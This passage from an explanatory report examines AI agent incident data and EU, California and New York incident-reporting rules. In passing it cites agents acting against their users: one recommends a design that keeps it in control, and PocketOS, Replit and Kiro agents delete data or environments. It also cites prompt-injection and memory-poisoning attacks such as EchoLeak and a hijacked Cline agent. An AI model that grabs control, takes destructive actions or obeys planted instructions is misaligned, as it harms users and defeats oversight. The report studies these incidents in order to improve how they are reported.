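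The sample is also too small for such a rare event. Opus gave 5 or more points to 895 of the 183,420 posts, or about 0.5%. If it wrongly gave that score to one post in 400, those errors would account for about 460 of the 895. A test of 52 posts could easily miss an error that rare. Opus was prompted to choose the lower score when in doubt, which should have reduced such errors, but by an unknown amount. Experts could settle the question by rating a random sample of the 895.

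Many of the posts also rely on the AI's statements about itself. In one, an agent recommended a design that would have kept it in charge, then "admitted" to a bias toward control when the user confronted it. That admission is weak evidence, just like the confessions of the Replit and PocketOS agents. The researchers warn about relying on a model's reasoning text, and the same caution applies to its admissions.

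Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first model rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion of scheming doesn't fully explain the increase. But OpenClaw and several new coding models came out during those months, and many more people may have been using agents. Users may also have become better at posting the screenshots that the scoring required. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities and say their method can't show whether models became more likely to scheme.

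Short summaries rarely included these qualifications. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* reports a change in the models' behavior in its headline and gives the number of transcripts as "over 18,000", about a tenth of the correct figure. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) records the whole study as one entry in the incident monitor, so the same research can count as one incident or 698.

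Other collections produce different totals because they count different things.

| Collection | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 698 | Incidents on X that a model gave at least 5 points, over five months |
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 | Events, campaigns and vulnerabilities since 2022, with or without harm |
| Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* | 344 | Cases of damage by agents relevant to businesses, from more than 7,200 reports |
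| METR | 44 | Cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intention |

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has the narrowest definition. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists only cases in which the agent took steps clearly against what the user wanted, and rates each for overreach and deception. Cyera, which sells data security, also advertises its study with a second figure, 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The same event can appear in several of these collections, so adding their totals would be meaningless.

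### Which incidents companies must report

A legal duty to report would make the record depend less on who chooses to publish. Current reporting laws cover only a small part of the cases described here.

In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. High-risk uses include hiring and critical infrastructure, but an ordinary coding or email agent would not normally qualify. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the article has applied since August 2, 2026. Shaffer Shane and colleagues put the reporting deadlines at 2 to 15 days.

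A security compromise triggers this duty only if it leads to a kind of harm that the Act defines. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that flaws such as EchoLeak and the Copilot settings flaw would fall outside Article 73 without such harm. A company could therefore discover that an attacker had controlled its agent for weeks and, if it found no such harm, have nothing to report under this article.

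The EU has also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until August 2, 2028, for the products covered by Annex I. The postponed requirements include keeping logs that might explain an incident, so the duty to report incidents came into effect first.

Commitment 9 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how providers of the most capable models should report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires these providers to report serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues consider the code the most detailed EU guidance on incident reporting. The code also recognizes that companies must collect some information in advance because they can't reconstruct it all after an incident.

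Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law mainly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a deleted database would not normally count. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier models, takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the legal news service Mondaq reported in April 2026.

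### What a useful report would contain

Pustozerova and colleagues used input from 23 experts to propose 17 fields for reports on compromised agents. An ordinary security report might name the vulnerable program and the attacker's address. An agent can cause harm through a long series of steps that each look harmless, so the proposed reports would record the whole series. Information from several of the fields could have answered questions that remain open in the cases above.

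| Proposed information | Question it could help answer |
|---|---|
| All messages between user and agent | Did Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent lose her instruction when the harness shortened the conversation? |
| Reasoning text | What did the PocketOS agent generate before it deleted the storage volume? |
| Source and version of outside data | Did an issue title hijack Cline's agent before the theft of the publishing token? |
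| Autonomy allowed by design and used in practice | Did Kiro ask for approval before it deleted the environment? |
| Tools available, and each call with its arguments and result | Did OpenClaw users or their agents run the fake installers from ClawHub? |

The other fields cover what the agent read and wrote, its effects on the operating system, the limits of trust between the agent's parts, and the identity and credentials it used. If one agent gave work to another, the report should also state who started the task and what the agents sent each other.

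Most of the evidence about an incident has to be recorded before anyone knows the incident has happened. The AI Act's logging rules require companies to keep logs for at least six months, but they don't list fields for tool calls or changes to an agent's memory. An attacker could plant an instruction in that memory and wait more than six months before using it. By then, a company that kept its logs only for the legal minimum might have deleted the evidence.

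A full record would also contain a lot of private information. For EchoLeak, it would include the internal documents that Copilot had added to the prompt, which are what the attacker wanted to steal. The proposal also lists authentication tokens. Investigators need to know which token an agent used and what the token allowed it to do, but a report that included a working token would be a security risk. An identifier for the token and a description of its permissions would usually be enough.

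EU data protection law requires organizations to limit the personal data they collect, which conflicts with keeping every message in case of a future incident. Companies may also underreport if they fear revealing trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues add that someone could attack a company expecting the mandatory report to reveal confidential information. If a compromised agent can change its own logs, or another agent helps write the report, the attacker may be able to influence what investigators see.

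Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for the public, researchers trying to reproduce an incident, and courts. Public reports would use fixed categories instead of free text, each broad enough to cover several incidents. This protects victims but hides important details. A category such as "agent deleted data" would combine Gemini CLI's failed folder move with the PocketOS deletion, although they had different causes and need different fixes.

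European aviation shows that mandatory reporting can work while protecting people who report from punishment for honest mistakes. Its rules also cover voluntary reports and remove identifying details. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a similar approach for Article 73. This might encourage companies to report more openly, but the article would still exclude compromises that caused none of the harms defined in the Act.
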